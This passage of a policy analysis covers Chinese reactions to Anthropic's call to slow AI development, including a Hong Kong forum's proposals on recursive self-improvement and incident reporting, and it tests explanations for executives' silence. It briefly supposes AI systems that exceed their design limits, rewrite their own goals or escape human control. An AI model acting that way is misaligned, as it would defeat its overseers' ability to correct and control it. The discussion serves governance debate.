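In September, Global Times had published replies from academics it selected. One of them, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's institute on international AI governance, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Others could speak at more length at the forum held in early December at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, after Amodei and Altman had published further essays. In his, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* summarises the South China Morning Post's report.

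"Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. He argued that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry. He said restrictions should instead target systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

Xue Lan, the moderator, warned that the companies building leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If so, regulators could not rely on developers to identify the systems that fall under Gao's exception before one misbehaved. They would need reliable tests before release, or development slow enough to leave a margin of safety. Amodei wants a slowdown partly so that such tests can catch up. Gao's exception and Amodei's proposal are therefore closer than they appear in headlines about the forum, though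 Gao would restrict far fewer systems.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI development, not powerful people with vested interests. He used civil aviation as a model because it combines strict safety rules with innovation, and he called for mandatory reporting of AI incidents. Besides requiring incident reports, aviation regulators certify new aircraft before they carry passengers and can ground them after a crash, so similar rules for AI would sometimes require companies to delay or suspend the use of their systems.

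Gong also wanted China and the United States to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents each side must report, so that they could implement the incident notification mechanism announced after their September summit. The mechanism's current status is unclear.

Panellists reportedly agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement. Chinese academic institutions are also working on it. In a paper described by Inc. Russia, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory set out five stages towards systems that improve themselves without people. They thought genuine self-improvement would require strict safeguards, including verified environments for testing each update before use. Kanchwala's account of the forum is not a complete guide to academic opinion, since it does not mention Andrew Yao or Zeng Yi, who have given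 some of the starkest Chinese warnings.

### Testing the three explanations

No company head is known to have supported Amodei, but this proves little because all three explanations predict it. Officials objected to the measures aimed at China, a slowdown combined with chip controls would hurt the companies' business, and the academics who spoke in Hong Kong did not want a general slowdown either. The explanations differ more in what they predict company heads would say or do instead.

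| Explanation | Prediction for company heads | Record up to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State policy | They repeat the official reply or leave the subject to officials | No known repetition; no direct reply |
| Business interest | They keep building, and speak about customers, chips and profits | Zhipu funds self-training models; Tsai promotes open models in Europe; Robin Li talks about revenue |
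| Academic influence | They accept the danger and ask for narrower limits or incident reporting | Tang names risks to human oversight; no known request for limits |

Officials and state newspapers had used many phrases such as "fearmongering" and "Cold War", but no head of the six companies is known to have repeated them about Amodei. This is evidence against the idea that company heads simply repeat what the state says. Their silence fits well with the weaker idea that they avoid a subject once officials have spoken about it. But ordinary caution could also explain the silence, especially at companies that Anthropic had accused of distillation. Only comments made over the weekend of 12 and 13 September, before the ministry answered, could have helped distinguish the two explanations, and few executives comment on a long essay that quickly.

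State pressure explains less well why the company heads were also silent on safety cooperation. By 15 September, China Daily had supported talks with the United States and the Foreign Ministry had called for safeguards against loss of control, so Yan or Wu could have offered to exchange incident reports with OpenAI while staying close to Beijing's position. DeepSeek may be an exception if Liang still needs approval to speak to the media.

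Business interest better explains that omission, because a company gains little from offering to show its failures to a competitor. It also fits what Tsai and Robin Li chose to discuss. The companies' actions are weaker evidence for it, since Tang had announced in July the plan for models that train themselves, and DeepSeek had released its model before the essay appeared. We also can't use the episode to distinguish business interest from the belief that Chan describes, because a company short of computing power has both a commercial reason to hurry and a technical reason to think that danger is distant.

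Tang's case offers some evidence of academic influence. But he had signed the scientists' warning about loss of human control two years before his November remark, so the remark does not show that the forums or Amodei's essay changed his mind. Zhang Peng's silence is harder to interpret. Backing a ban on superintelligence had not hurt Zhipu, but supporting Amodei would have meant siding with a competitor who wanted Zhipu to have fewer chips. His silence is therefore not a sign that he has abandoned his view, though he could have restated it without endorsing the chip controls.

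Gong's proposal for incident reporting would be a fairer test of academic influence than Amodei's essay, because it comes from a Chinese academic, would not require any company to fall behind and does not mention chips. If academic influence were strong, Zhang or Tang should support the proposal before Beijing makes reporting compulsory. If business interest mattered more, they would probably wait, since a company that reports its accidents when others do not gives its competitors an advantage.
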